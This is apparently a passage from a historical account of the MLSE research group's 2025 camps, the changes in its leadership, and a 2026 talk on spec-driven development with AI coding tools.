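The winter camp almost certainly took place, because the organisers of the optimisation group promised in the undated text for the 2025 summer camp to report on its discussions, along with interviews with experts in mathematical optimisation, materials research and control engineering. Its exact dates, venue and attendance are unknown. It was separate from the Winter Workshop in Miyajima for which Ishikawa and colleagues had proposed their session in 2018, since that workshop belonged to the Information Processing Society.

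Maruyama planned to use both the winter and summer camps in the same year, so the winter camp did not replace the summer one. It is unclear whether MLSE had held winter camps before. He mentioned the February meeting without explaining it, so he probably expected the steering committee to know about it already, either from earlier winter camps or because the committee was planning the first one.

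The organisers' later text differs from Maruyama's original plan in several ways. He had planned for the core members to decide in June whether the group had a future and to settle in July how to run it. According to the later text, the group launched in December 2024, before the winter camp where he had hoped to find those members. The half-day planned for the summer camp had become a session of 45 or 90 minutes, depending on the content, and talks by outside experts were now a possibility rather than a certainty. This may mean that fewer people were interested than he had hoped, or simply that other groups also needed time. There is no public record of the session or the 2025 summer camp itself beyond these plans.

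There is evidence that MLSE still existed in 2026, but none that it held a camp that year. In *MLOps に至るまで* ("The path to MLOps"), slides dated 29 May, Sugiyama (2026) describes himself as lead researcher at the company Citadel AI and chair of MLSE. JSSST's list of its groups, which names Imai as chair, is therefore probably out of date. If so, the position of chair has passed from someone at a public research institute in 2018 to people at two companies, first Idein and then Citadel AI.

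The slides come from Sugiyama's own talk, not from a camp, but one of their subjects, spec-driven development, would have been familiar to MLSE's founders. In this method, a programmer describes what a program should do, and an AI tool turns the description into written requirements and then generates code from them. Sugiyama traces the method to Kiro, a programming tool from Amazon Web Services. For the payroll program, the specification again comes before the code, as software engineers have long wanted. For the scratch detector, the method helps only with the surrounding software, such as the rule that stops the line when the pictures become too dark, because the detector itself still has no written specification.
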